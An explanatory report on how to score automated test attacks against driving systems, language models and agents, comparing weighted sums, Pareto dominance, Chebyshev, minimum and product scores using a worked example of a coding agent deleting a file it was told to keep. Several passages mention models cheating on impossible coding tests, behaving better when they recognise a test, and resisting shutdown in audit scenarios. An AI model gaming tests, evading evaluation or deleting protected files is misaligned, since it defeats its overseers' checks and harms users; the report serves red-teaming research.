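# Scoring test attacks on AI systems when an unwanted behaviour has several conflicting conditions

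## What a score for a test attack has to do

Developers test an AI system partly by trying to make it misbehave. With a driving system, they stage traffic in a simulator until the car leaves its lane or hits something. With a language model, they send requests and read the replies. People can write such tests by hand, but some failures occur only once in many thousands of attempts, so testers leave much of the work to a search program. The program makes *test attacks*, which are inputs or scenarios meant to bring out a particular unwanted behaviour, and runs them against the *system under test*, which may be a model, agent or vehicle controller. Software engineers call this search-based testing, and they used it on ordinary programs long before it was applied to chatbots.

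The search program needs a score to decide, after each run, whether to alter that attempt and try it again. Scoring is fairly easy when the unwanted behaviour is one simple event, such as a car leaving its lane. It is harder when several conditions must hold at once and meeting one makes another harder to meet. For example, a tester may want to know whether an agent will do damage in response to a request that an ordinary user could send. Bizarre requests often lead to damage more readily, but the tester learns less from them about ordinary users.

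### The test loop

*Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2019) describes the loop for a highway autopilot. The test scenario has ten adjustable numbers: the starting position, pull-away time and target speed of each of three other cars, and the time when one of them changes lane. The search begins with a batch of settings, which may come from old tests, an expert or a random generator. A simulator runs each one with the driving system in control. A *fitness function* turns the result of each run into a number, and an optimiser uses these numbers to choose new settings for the simulator to run. This continues until the time runs out or the optimiser fails to find anything better.

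In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) use a common kind of optimiser that borrows from biological evolution. The program picks promising attempts as parents, mixes their features, adds small random changes, runs the offspring and ranks the results. It also replaces some of the poorer attempts with random ones to keep the search varied.

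Searches for attacks on language models use the same loop with different parts. *T-MAP* (2026) describes a search for failures in agents that use tools such as e-mail and file systems. One language model rewrites earlier attacks, the agent under test carries them out or refuses, and another model, the *judge*, scores the record of the run. An attack that scores higher replaces the old one. Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic first released in 2025, works through conversation instead. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an "auditor" model invents a user, talks to the system under test and rolls the conversation back when it meets resistance. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions.

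### Did it happen, and how close did it come?

The *oracle* is the rule that decides, yes or no, whether a run shows the unwanted behaviour. The *fitness function* scores runs so that they can be compared, especially those that don't show the behaviour. Sorokin and colleagues keep the two separate in their formal definition of a testing problem, which consists of the system under test, the range of possible inputs, one or more fitness functions, and an oracle. In their lane-keeping example, each input is a road. The fitness function returns the largest distance between the car and the centre line, and the oracle reports a failure when that distance passes a threshold. If the threshold is one metre and the car strays 20 centimetres on one road and 90 on another, the oracle returns "no" for both, and only the fitness function shows that the second road is the one to work on.

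The oracle's yes/no answer is a poor score because it rates all failed attempts equally. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2025) illustrates this with a toy program that takes a whole number *x* and behaves specially only when *x* is 42. A standard 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a search using the yes/no score would need some two billion guesses on average. A better score is the distance from the target, |*x* − 42|, with smaller distances better. An input of 500 then beats 1,000, and 50 beats 500. A search that lengthens its steps while they help and shortens them when it overshoots will reach 42 in a hundred runs or so.

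In the 23 real web services that Sahin and colleagues examined, the scores were mostly flat across the space of inputs, and yes/no variables in the code were a primary reason. Testers call a flat stretch a plateau. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on speeding up searches guided by such scores, calls the extreme case a needle-in-a-haystack landscape, where the search gets little or no guidance until it is very close to the target.

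Hauer and colleagues make the same point about traffic. If every scenario that lacks the wanted manoeuvre gets the same bad score, the optimiser "will perform like random selection". They use a flat penalty only for the requirement that the autopilot change lanes at all, because many random settings produce a lane change and the optimiser can find one by guessing.

Usually, few prompts will make a well-trained language model show the unwanted behaviour. In the *T-MAP* experiments, prompts written in a single attempt, with no search, got the agent to carry out the full harmful aim in 1.9% of cases on average. The agent refused in 87.8%. In the remaining tenth or so, it did something but failed to finish, and a yes/no score would count these cases the same as refusals. *T-MAP* instead grades each run on four levels: refusal, tool calls that end in an error, partial completion, and full completion.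 Sarah Schwettmann of the research organisation Transluce describes the same difficulty in her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. Her group trained "investigator" models to find very rare behaviours, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, but the reward came too seldom for the investigators to learn from, so the group had to construct a smoother one.

A graded score is still only a stand-in for closeness, and a search can climb it and get stuck. *T-MAP* included a simpler evolutionary search for comparison. It brought refusals down to 23.1%, yet only 32.5% of its attacks reached full completion, so over two fifths ended somewhere in between. The happiest arrangement is one where a single number does both jobs. Hauer and colleagues measure the gap between the car's actual distance from the vehicle ahead and the safe distance at that moment, and take the smallest value over the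 whole run:

fitness = min over time of (actual distance − safe distance)

They search for low values. A value below zero is a violation, so the sign determines whether a run was unsafe, and the size guides the search by showing how close a safe run came to being unsafe. This works because keeping a safe distance is a single requirement with a natural unit. Damage done in response to an ordinary request involves two requirements, that the damage occurs and that the request is ordinary, and they have no obvious unit in common.

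### Conditions, objectives, constraints and preferences

*The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) analyses attacks on image classifiers as an optimisation problem and a method for solving it. The problem consists of a quantity to optimise and a set of admissible inputs. Testing for behaviour with several parts requires a few more distinctions.

- A *condition* is something that must be true for the run to count as the unwanted behaviour.
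- An *objective* is a number that says how far an attack meets a condition or a wish.
- A *hard constraint* is a limit that an attack must satisfy before its other scores matter at all.
- A *preference* is something that the tester would like but can do without. If an attack succeeds in 300 words and the tester was hoping for 30, it has still succeeded.

An objective need not matter all the way up. Hauer and colleagues separate goals that a scenario only has to fulfil from goals worth pushing further. Two cars either change lanes at the same time or they don't, and once they do, the score for timing stays at zero, the best value. A breach of the safe distance can always be worse. (They nest the goals inside one another to get a single score, a form of strict priority.)

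The tester decides which role each quality plays, and that choice affects the results. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) generate dangerous manoeuvres for a car that shares the road with the system under test. They treat natural-looking driving as a matter of degree and respect for the road map as a hard constraint, because a path through a building is invalid. When they removed the map constraint, their generator learned to take off-road shortcuts. A penalty for leaving the road helped, but a strict precondition helped more, keeping nearly 90% of the paths on the map. *SaFeR* (2026) adds the constraint that a driver could in principle escape the dangerous situation, since testers learn nothing about the driving system from an unavoidable collision.

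For language models, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, treat the innocuousness of a query as a constraint. They search for kinds of everyday query that lead a model to break one of twelve rules of conduct. They derived the rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and applied them to other companies' models as well. One trained model scores how badly the response breaks a rule, *r*, and another scores how innocuous the query is, *f*. The overall score is *r* if *f* reaches a threshold τ, and a fixed minimum if it does not. With a low τ the search turns up malicious queries, and with a high τ entirely innocent ones. One such search found that GPT-4.1-Mini often recommended contraband when users asked for lists of useful items for surviving prison. The scoring rule is simple and plainly works, but it puts a plateau back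 into the search, because every query below the threshold gets the same minimum score, however close it comes.

Petri has an optional realism filter with a default minimum score of 0.6. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the filter sends implausible messages back for the auditor to rewrite before the system under test sees them.

### How the conditions conflict

Scoring attacks in driving tests takes thought because the most harmful attacks are not the most ordinary ones. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) identifies balancing the exposure of failures against realism as the field's central challenge.

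Nie and colleagues measured this trade-off. Their generator has a weight that runs from 0 (favour realistic driving) to 1 (favour attacks that succeed). Against a car that only replays a recorded route, raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 increased the success rate from 16% to 50% and the penalty for unnatural behaviour from 0.33 to 0.48. Raising it to 1 increased success to 76% and the penalty to 1.43. The second step therefore added fewer percentage points of success than the first (26 against 34) but increased the penalty by about six times as much. Against a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, the penalties were almost the same, but success rose only from 11% to 14% to 28%. How much realism is lost for a given gain in success therefore depends on how far the search already favours success and on which system it is testing.

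The evidence from language models is more mixed. Realism matters there because a highly tuned prompt may never occur in real use, as Rahn and colleagues point out, and because many capable models recognise tests and behave better in them. Anthropic revised Petri's scenarios to look more like real use, partly by making the opportunities for misconduct subtler and placing them later in the conversation. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and concluded that the likely explanation was that the models had not noticed the opportunities. Anthropic also notes that some unrealistic features, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals, are what triggers the behaviour, so removing them changes what the test measures.

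In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found a case where the conditions did not visibly conflict. They gave coding agents a bug to fix and a test that could not pass, and told them to leave the tests alone. To measure realism, they showed a judge one audit transcript and one real transcript and counted how often the judge took the audit for the real one. Giving the auditor genuine system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised that figure from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated did not change significantly. The same resources barely helped in a scenario about an AI resisting shutdown. There the figure stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario itself, and then reached only 15%. It seems that a tester can often make the surroundings of a request more lifelike without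 changing the behaviour being tested, but runs into trouble when the request itself is odd.

### Five attacks on a coding agent

This report compares all the scoring schemes on one small example. A coding agent has access to a user's files, and the user has told it to keep a particular file. The unwanted behaviour is that the agent deletes the file anyway, in response to a request that an ordinary user might send. Each test attack has a value between 0 and 1 on each of two objectives, and higher is better for the tester. *R* measures how closely the attack resembles an ordinary request. *H* measures how far the agent goes towards deleting the file, from 0 if it never considers doing so to 1 if it deletes the file. The values in the example are invented.

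| Attack | R (ordinary request) | H (towards deletion) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.91 | 0.02 |

The file survives in all five runs, so the oracle returns "no" each time and can't distinguish between them. A looks like everyday work, and the agent behaves almost perfectly. In C, the agent comes very close to the unwanted behaviour, but hardly any real user would send the request. B and D fall between A and C, both in realism and in how close the agent comes to the unwanted behaviour. E resembles A but is slightly more realistic, and it has almost no effect on the agent.

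Some comparisons don't require weighing *R* against *H*. One attack *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The attacks that no other known attack dominates form the *Pareto front*.

B dominates D because it scores 0.45 on both *R* and *H*, while D scores 0.40 on both. In the other nine pairs, neither member dominates the other. A has a higher *R* than B and C but a lower *H*. C has the highest *H*, so nothing can dominate it. Nothing dominates E either, because its *R* is 0.01 higher than A's, although few testers would want to use another run on it. The front therefore consists of A, B, C and E.

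Dominance also depends on which objectives the tester chose to measure. In Nie and colleagues' comparison of scenario generators, a simple rule-based method beat one called CAT on success (100% against 95%) and on the penalty for unnatural behaviour (2.8 against 8.9), so it dominates CAT on those two objectives. But CAT had a lower penalty for physically implausible motion (3.1 against 5.6), so neither method dominates when all three objectives are counted.

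Pareto algorithms keep the whole front and work on all of it, but they still have to choose which attack to build on in the next run. There is a case for each candidate. C needs only to become ordinary, which might take a little rewording, or might be impossible if the agent goes astray because the request is so odd. A has the opposite problem. B has to improve more on both objectives, but it isn't very far off on either.

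## Weighted sums and why the weights are hard to choose

A tester can settle the choice between A, B and C by turning the two objectives into one number. The tester picks a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and gives each attack the score

score = *w* × *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

This is a *weighted sum*. The score depends almost entirely on how ordinary the request is when *w* is close to 1, and on how near the agent came to deleting the file when *w* is close to 0.

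### The score on the five attacks

| Attack | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.75 | *w* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

A scores 0.10 + 0.80*w* and C scores 0.90 − 0.80*w*, so C leads while *w* is below 0.5 and they tie at 0.5. A then leads until *w* reaches 8/9 (about 0.89), where E overtakes it because its realism is 0.01 higher. Above that point the sum ranks all five attacks by *R* alone, so a large enough weight amounts to a strict priority order.

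B never ranks first, and at equal weights it ranks fourth, behind even E, which has almost no effect on the agent. A search that kept only the top three of the five would discard B.

Small changes in the weight can matter a great deal or not at all. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, point out that people can usually say which of two objectives matters more, but would struggle to justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over 0.67 and 0.33. Among the five attacks, A wins with either pair of weights. The choice between 0.88 and 0.90 does affect the result, but a tester is unlikely to have an opinion on which is better.

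### Why no weight selects B

B beats A only when *w* is below about 0.44, and it beats C only when *w* is above about 0.56, so no weight lets B beat both. The scores of A and C always add up to 1.00, so the higher of the two is always at least 0.50, while B scores 0.45.

A graph with *R* along the bottom and *H* up the side shows the same thing. All points with the same score lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right, and *w* sets the slope. The winner is the last attack the line touches as it slides outwards, at a fixed slope, from the corner where both objectives are zero. The line from C to A passes through (0.5, 0.5), and B is just below it at (0.45, 0.45). Whatever its slope, the sliding line passes B before it has passed both A and C, so B never wins. If B had scored 0.51 on both objectives, it could have won, but only for *w* between about 0.49 and 0.51.

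The argument works for any number of attacks and objectives because the weighted score of an average is the average of the weighted scores. If some average of other attacks is better than a given attack on every objective, at least one of those others outscores it, whatever the weights. If there is no such average, some choice of weights puts the attack first or tied for first. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the usual terms, calling an undominated point *supported* if some weights select it and *unsupported* if none do, as with B.

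Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explained the general result geometrically. When higher scores are better, weighted sums find points from all parts of a Pareto front only if the front bulges outwards, towards the corner where every objective is at its best. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tried 99 different weights on an artificial front that curves the wrong way. Every point on the front was undominated, but each weight selected one of its two ends.

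Weighted sums correctly rule out dominated attacks as long as every weight is above zero, because an attack that dominates another always has a higher score. D is dominated, so it can't win either.

The unwanted behaviour has to happen in a single run, and no single request is half A and half C. The fact that A and C average 0.50 on both objectives is therefore not a good reason for B to lose, though it would be if the tester cared about averages over many runs.

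Losing B does more harm during a search than at the end of one, because the search can't build new attempts from one it has discarded. Chen and Li (2022), in *The Weights can be Harmful*, give an example with five candidate solutions. The candidate with the worst weighted score is also the closest to the best solution available, so a weighted search that has to drop one candidate drops the most promising one.

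### Weights are also unit conversions

A weight sets an exchange rate. At *w* = 0.75, a gain of 0.01 in *R* makes up for a loss of 0.03 in *H*. This rate depends on the scales the tester uses. Suppose the judge marks *H* from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. At equal weights, C now scores 4.55 and A scores 0.95, and A wins only if *w* is above 0.91. A weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean "equally important" until someone has fixed the units.

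Chen and Li describe how engineers often choose weights. A stakeholder says that a program's speed is three times as important as its memory use, and the engineer enters 0.75 and 0.25. But the stakeholder hasn't said how many milliseconds are worth how many megabytes, which the engineer needs to know to combine the two measurements in a sum.

Weights are easier to choose when the objectives share a range. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), an attacker model earns a reward for drawing toxic replies, plus bonuses for novel prompts. A weight of 1.0 worked best for two of the novelty bonuses, probably because they and the main reward all run from 0 to 1. But the same score can still mean different things for different objectives. If a judge gives most requests at least 0.8 for realism, an *R* of 0.9 is ordinary, while an *H* of 0.9 may be very rare.

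### A high score can buy off a failure

A sixth request that any user might send, and that the agent handles perfectly, would have an *R* of 1 and an *H* of 0. With equal weights it would score 0.50, the same as A and C and higher than B, even though it is useless as a test attack.

Both objectives already run from 0 to 1, so the problem comes from adding them, not from their units. Frommann calls the weighted sum "fully compensatory", meaning that a large enough gain on one objective makes up for any loss on another. This makes it unsuitable for two conditions that must both hold, though it works for qualities that can substitute for each other.

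*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) describes an attacker model whose attacks should succeed, resemble a given example, vary in style and be fairly short. Multiplying the rewards for these four goals was the most effective way to achieve them all at once, because a reward near zero for any one goal brings down the whole product.

### The easiest objective takes over

The effect of a fixed weight can change during a search, because an objective's influence on the ranking also depends on how much the current attempts differ on it. Suppose an early batch of attacks has *R* values from 0.1 to 0.9 and *H* values from 0 to 0.05. Even if *w* is only 0.1, two attempts' scores can differ by up to 0.08 because of realism, but by at most 0.045 because of progress towards deletion. The search therefore selects mainly for realism, although the tester meant it to count for only a tenth of the score.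 Once every attempt has an *R* of about 0.95, the ranking depends almost entirely on *H*. But by then the whole batch may resemble E, and small changes to such requests may never bring the agent closer to deletion.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) observed this in *GDPO* while training language models to solve competition mathematics. A model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The length reward was much easier to earn, and one small model reached the maximum within about 100 training steps while its correctness dropped. After training on the plain sum of the two rewards, its accuracy on problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition, had fallen from 29.8% to 23.1%.

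When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length for a larger model from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of over-long answers on the AIME moved by no more than 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only when they cut the weight to 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under the standard training method, this raised the larger model's AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, although the share of over-long answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. With the reward restricted this way, adjusting the weight had the expected effect.

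These models were solving problems, but attackers have the same incentive. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes an attacker whose prompts are scored on fluency, adherence to a set strategy and faithfulness to the assigned goal. The faithfulness score multiplies the rest, to prevent the attacker from "drifting to easier but off-target attacks".

### A weighted sum over six threat categories

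*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted sum where it fits rather better. Its program looks for failures of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in six categories that include data leaks, misuse of tools and deliberate underperformance. A detector gives each reply a score between 0 and 1 in every category. The program weights each score by its category's importance and looks for the set of attacks with the highest total.

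The terms of this sum are alternatives. A reply that leaks data is a failure whether or not it also misuses a tool, so a high score in one category can reasonably make up for a zero in another.

Over the whole set of attacks, however, the same trade would let many data leaks make up for never testing tool use. Wei and colleagues therefore treat three requirements as constraints instead of adding them to the sum. The set has a maximum size, must be diverse enough, and must include successes in a minimum share of the categories. The full program found 47 vulnerabilities across all six categories. Without the coverage constraint, it still found 44, but in only two categories. Without the diversity constraint, it found 39 in four categories.

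Neither the sum nor the constraints include realism. The instructions for the model that writes the attacks mention it, but nothing measures it. The formulation therefore has no counterpart to *R*, so its good results are only weak evidence of whether a weighted sum can handle a conflict between *R* and *H*.

Wei and colleagues use a second weighted sum to rank confirmed findings. Experts mark each finding from 1 to 10 for severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility, with weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. A total of 7 or more counts as "high-severity". A finding with a severity of 3 and full marks for everything else would total 7.2 and, oddly, count as "high-severity", because its other marks compensate for its low severity.

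### When a weighted sum is the right score

Weighted sums remain common in red teaming, partly because reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its better outputs) normally needs a single reward for each output. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), for example, the attacker's reward is a weighted sum of its results against several target models, plus a term for meaning and minus a penalty related to diversity. Adding terms is easy to program but can disrupt training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that an extra reward for diversity sometimes produced a better attacker but also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed.

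Weighted sums also require little computation. Chen and Li compared weighted search with Pareto search on 38 software systems and projects, in tasks such as tuning a program's settings and planning its next release. Weighted search reached a given quality with fewer resources. Given enough time, Pareto search found significantly better solutions in up to 77% of cases, even though Chen and Li judged every solution by the stakeholder's own weights. The study is only indirect evidence about test attacks, because it left out the generation of software tests. The usual score there, how much of the code the tests exercise, does not reliably track how many faults they find. Where each simulator run takes a long time, a tester may have to stop before Pareto search overtakes weighted search.

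A weighted sum is the correct score if the tester accepts a fixed exchange rate between the conditions. For example, a tester might care only about what an agent's mistakes cost to repair. An attack that makes the agent delete a file and send a wrong invoice then costs the sum of the two repairs, and the repair prices are the weights. Similarly, if a tester would always give up 0.01 of *R* for 0.01 of *H*, and vice versa, then A and C would be better than B.

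The weighted sum also does little harm if the front bulges outwards. Results from Nie and colleagues, who generated dangerous traffic, suggest that this can happen. Against the car that replayed a recorded route, their middle setting had an unnatural-driving penalty of 0.48, whereas a straight line between their two extreme settings would give about 0.95 at the same success rate. Three points are weak evidence, though. A tester also rarely knows the shape of the front before searching, which is why the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) considers weighted sums problematic.

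### What the usual repairs fix

Normalising puts the objectives on a common scale before adding them, usually by subtracting each objective's lowest value and dividing by its range. This stops a ten-point judge from outweighing a one-point judge merely because its scale is larger. However, B still cannot be reached, because stretching an axis keeps straight lines straight, and a perfect *R* can still offset an *H* of zero.

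If the program takes the range from the lowest and highest values found so far, a single new attack can change every score. Before the search finds C, the *H* values of the other four attacks run from 0.02 to 0.45. C raises the maximum to 0.90, so any difference in *H* between the older attacks then counts for about half as much. Chen and Li tested four approaches: no normalising, bounds set in advance, bounds updated during the search, and a formula that needs no bounds. None was best in every case, but they recommend updated bounds as the safest default.

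In reinforcement learning, it also matters whether rewards are normalised before or after they are added. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the standard method adds the rewards and then normalises the totals within a group of attempts. If one of two attempts earns nothing, the other gets the same normalised score whether it met one goal or both. Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately before adding them. This raised the small model's AIME accuracy from 23.1% to 29.4%, but the model still maximised the easy length reward first.

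A *weight sweep* repeats the search with many values of *w*, so the tester doesn't have to justify one value in advance. On the five attacks, searching with the nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 selects C four times, A three times and E once, with a tie between A and C at 0.5. The nine searches find only three attacks and miss B. Das and Dennis explain that evenly spaced weights tend to give unevenly spaced results even when a weighted sum can reach every point on the front.

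The program can also adjust the weights itself. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *DiveR-CT* that an earlier attacker with fixed weights did much worse against better-defended models. They turned two of its objectives, harmful replies and readable prompts, into thresholds. The weight on each rises while the attacks fall short of the threshold and falls once they meet it, so an easy objective doesn't keep dominating. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared five attackers using the same code in *RedRFT* and found that this approach beat fixed weights, though they tested it only with GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

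However, the thresholds apply to the average attack, and at any given moment the program still maximises a weighted sum. Suppose it searches for the most ordinary requests whose *H* averages at least 0.45. It can do better than B by producing nine copies of A for every seven of C, which gives an average *R* of 0.55.

*Chebyshev scoring* is the repair that brings B within reach. It measures how far an attack falls short of an ideal point, here *R* = 1 and *H* = 1, and counts only the larger weighted shortfall:

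distance = the larger of *w* × (1 − *R*) and (1 − *w*) × (1 − *H*)

The smallest distance wins. At equal weights B's distance is 0.275, against 0.45 for both A and C.

| Winner | Weighted sum | Chebyshev distance |
|---|---|---|
| C | *w* below 0.50 | *w* below 0.38 |
| B | never | *w* from 0.38 to 0.62 |
| A | *w* from 0.50 to 0.89 | *w* from 0.62 to 0.91 |
| E | *w* above 0.89 | *w* above 0.91 |

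According to *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023), trying all the weights in this way recovers the whole Pareto front. A Chebyshev-type score found almost every part of Frommann's difficult front, where the weighted sum had found only the two ends.

Chebyshev scoring also limits how much a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. At equal weights, the ordinary request that the agent handles perfectly has a distance of 0.50, the worst possible. Once realism is no longer the larger shortfall, raising it further doesn't improve the score, so the search can't keep making progress on an easy objective alone. However, the weights still depend on the units, and an extreme weight still selects E.

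The score also stays the same when whichever objective is already doing better improves further. Frommann adds a very small weighted sum to break the resulting ties. With equal weights and without that addition, Chebyshev scoring ranks the attacks by the lower of *R* and *H*.

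## Scores that require every condition: the minimum and the product

An attack counts only if both conditions hold, so a tester can reasonably score it by the lower of *R* and *H*, the score for the condition it is further from meeting. Multiplying the two scores has a similar effect. If every score were exactly 0 or 1, the minimum and the product would both match logical "and", giving 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

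| Attack | R | H | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Both rules put B first and D second, but they differ in how low B could score and still beat A and C. If B had the same score on both objectives, it would need more than 0.50 under an equally weighted sum, 0.30 under the product, and 0.10 under the minimum. The product still allows some compensation, because doubling one score makes up for halving the other, but the minimum allows none because it depends only on the lower score.

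A change of scale also affects them differently. If the judge marks *H* from 0 to 10, every product becomes ten times as large and the order stays the same. But A now has the higher minimum, because its scores are 0.90 and 1.0, while B still has a score of 0.45.

The product works only if a score of zero means "this condition does not hold at all". If the judge marks *H* from 1 to 10 instead, an ordinary request that the agent handles perfectly scores 1 × 1 = 1, more than C's 0.10 × 9.1 = 0.91. Negative scores are worse, because the scores of two failed conditions multiply to a positive number. A plain product is therefore unsuitable for much of vehicle testing, where scores are often margins that fall below zero.

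### Signal temporal logic

Engineers who test vehicles and other machines often write their requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. An example is "the speed stays below 120 km/h for the first 30 seconds". For any run, such a statement has a *robustness value*. The value is positive if the run satisfies the statement and negative if it does not, and its size shows by how much. Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, set out the usual rules:

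- For a simple inequality, the value is the margin, here 120 minus the speed.
- For "always", it is the smallest value over the period, and for "at some point" the largest.
- For "and", it is the smaller of the two values, and for "or" the larger.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

The statement has a value of 25 if the car's speed peaks at 95 km/h and −10 if it peaks at 130 km/h. The safe-distance score that Hauer and colleagues used for their highway autopilot is also the smallest margin over a run.

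*Falsification* is the search for a run in which a system breaks a formally stated requirement. The search program tries to push the robustness value below zero. According to *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019), most industrial requirements call for a certain event to trigger a certain countermeasure. A run breaks such a requirement only if the event occurs and the countermeasure fails, so the tester again must meet two conditions at once.

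### The scale problem

Suppose a tester wants a run in which a car exceeds 120 km/h and 4,780 rpm at the same moment. Each margin is the measured value minus its threshold. The score is the smaller of the two margins, and the tester searches for a run that raises it above zero. At 100 km/h and 3,000 rpm, the margins are −20 and −1,780, so the score is −1,780 and depends only on engine speed. The table compares this run with three others, before and after dividing each margin by its threshold.

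| Run | Margins | Minimum | Margins ÷ thresholds | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h, 3,000 rpm | −20 and −1,780 | −1,780 | −0.17 and −0.37 | −0.37 |
| 119 km/h, 3,000 rpm | −1 and −1,780 | −1,780 | −0.01 and −0.37 | −0.37 |
| 60 km/h, 3,100 rpm | −60 and −1,680 | −1,680 | −0.50 and −0.35 | −0.50 |
| 100 km/h, 4,500 rpm | −20 and −280 | −280 | −0.17 and −0.06 | −0.17 |

With the raw margins, the search ranks a car doing 60 km/h at 3,100 rpm above one doing 100 km/h at 3,000 rpm. At 100 km/h, road speed doesn't affect the score until the engine passes 4,760 rpm. After the division, that threshold falls to about 3,980 rpm, and the slower car ranks below the faster one. But dividing doesn't help the car that reached 119 km/h, which still gets the same score as at 100 km/h.

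Zhang and colleagues call this the *scale problem*. They note that measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make it worse, even though nothing about the car would have changed. They add that reading "and" as multiplication and "or" as addition doesn't solve the problem either. In this example, the car must always stay within one limit or the other, so the margins of 20 and 1,780 would be added, and the engine would account for nearly all of the total.

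The two thresholds come from a benchmark that Akazaki, Kumazawa and Hasuo (2017) used with a different requirement in *Causality-Aided Falsification*. Their requirement is that the car stay below both limits, so exceeding either one is a failure. The search then tries to reduce whichever margin is smaller, which is nearly always the one for road speed, even if the engine limit would be easier to exceed. Akazaki and colleagues gave the search an engineer's estimates of how likely each violation was, 1% for road speed and 10% for the engine. All ten trials succeeded with or without the estimates. Using them cut the average number of simulations from 23 to about 16 in one version and 14 in another, but neither version took less time.

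### Rescaling the margins

Dividing by the threshold fails if the threshold is zero, and it ignores how far the quantity can vary. Peltomäki and Porres instead divide by the largest possible margin. They consider a requirement that a car stay below 50 km/h for ten seconds or that its engine exceed 2,700 rpm at some point in 30 seconds. If the car peaks at 5 km/h and 1,000 rpm, the robustness value is 45, which comes from the speed condition. Dividing by the largest margin for the engine, 2,100, gives 0.02, which wrongly suggests that the car almost broke the requirement. Dividing by the largest margin for speed, 50, gives a more sensible 0.9.

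However, their method uses the raw margins to choose which condition determines the score, before rescaling the result. In the run at 100 km/h and 4,500 rpm, the engine condition still determines the score because its margin of 280 is larger than the speed margin of 20. The scaled value is 280/4,780, or about 0.06, although the car is 17% short of the target speed. Peltomäki and Porres introduced the method to produce numbers in a range that suits a neural network, but one condition can still mask another.

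Their search program trains one network to predict the scaled value and another to propose inputs. It found inputs that broke the requirement in all ten repetitions on eight of eleven benchmark tasks. None of their experiments compares scaled with unscaled values, so the results don't show how much the scaling contributed.

### Ranking attempts instead of comparing margins

Sato, Waga and Hasuo (2020), in *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis*, avoid comparing units. *Conjunctive synthesis* means finding an input that makes several requirements hold together. In their main example, a car must reach third gear within 30 seconds while staying at or below 60 km/h and 2,400 rpm. They give the margins for three inputs:

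| Input | Engine margin | Speed margin | Gear margin | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 |
| 3 | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 |

The minimum ranks input 1 first, in which the driver holds the brake down and never touches the throttle. Input 2 meets two of the requirements and misses the third by only 9 rpm.

Sato and colleagues treat one requirement as the objective and the others as constraints. Within each batch, they rank the attempts by how many constraints each one breaks and by how badly it breaks each constraint. Once at least one attempt satisfies every constraint, they also rank the attempts on the objective. Each attempt's score is the sum of its ranks, and the lowest score is best. Because ranks have no units, a requirement measured in larger numbers can't dominate the sum. Here the totals are 7, 5 and 8, so input 2 is best.

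They compared this with two versions of Breach, a standard falsification tool that uses the minimum. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials. The ranking method's results depend on which requirement serves as the objective, so the table shows the best and worst choices.

| Task | Minimum (two versions) | Ranking, best choice | Ranking, worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
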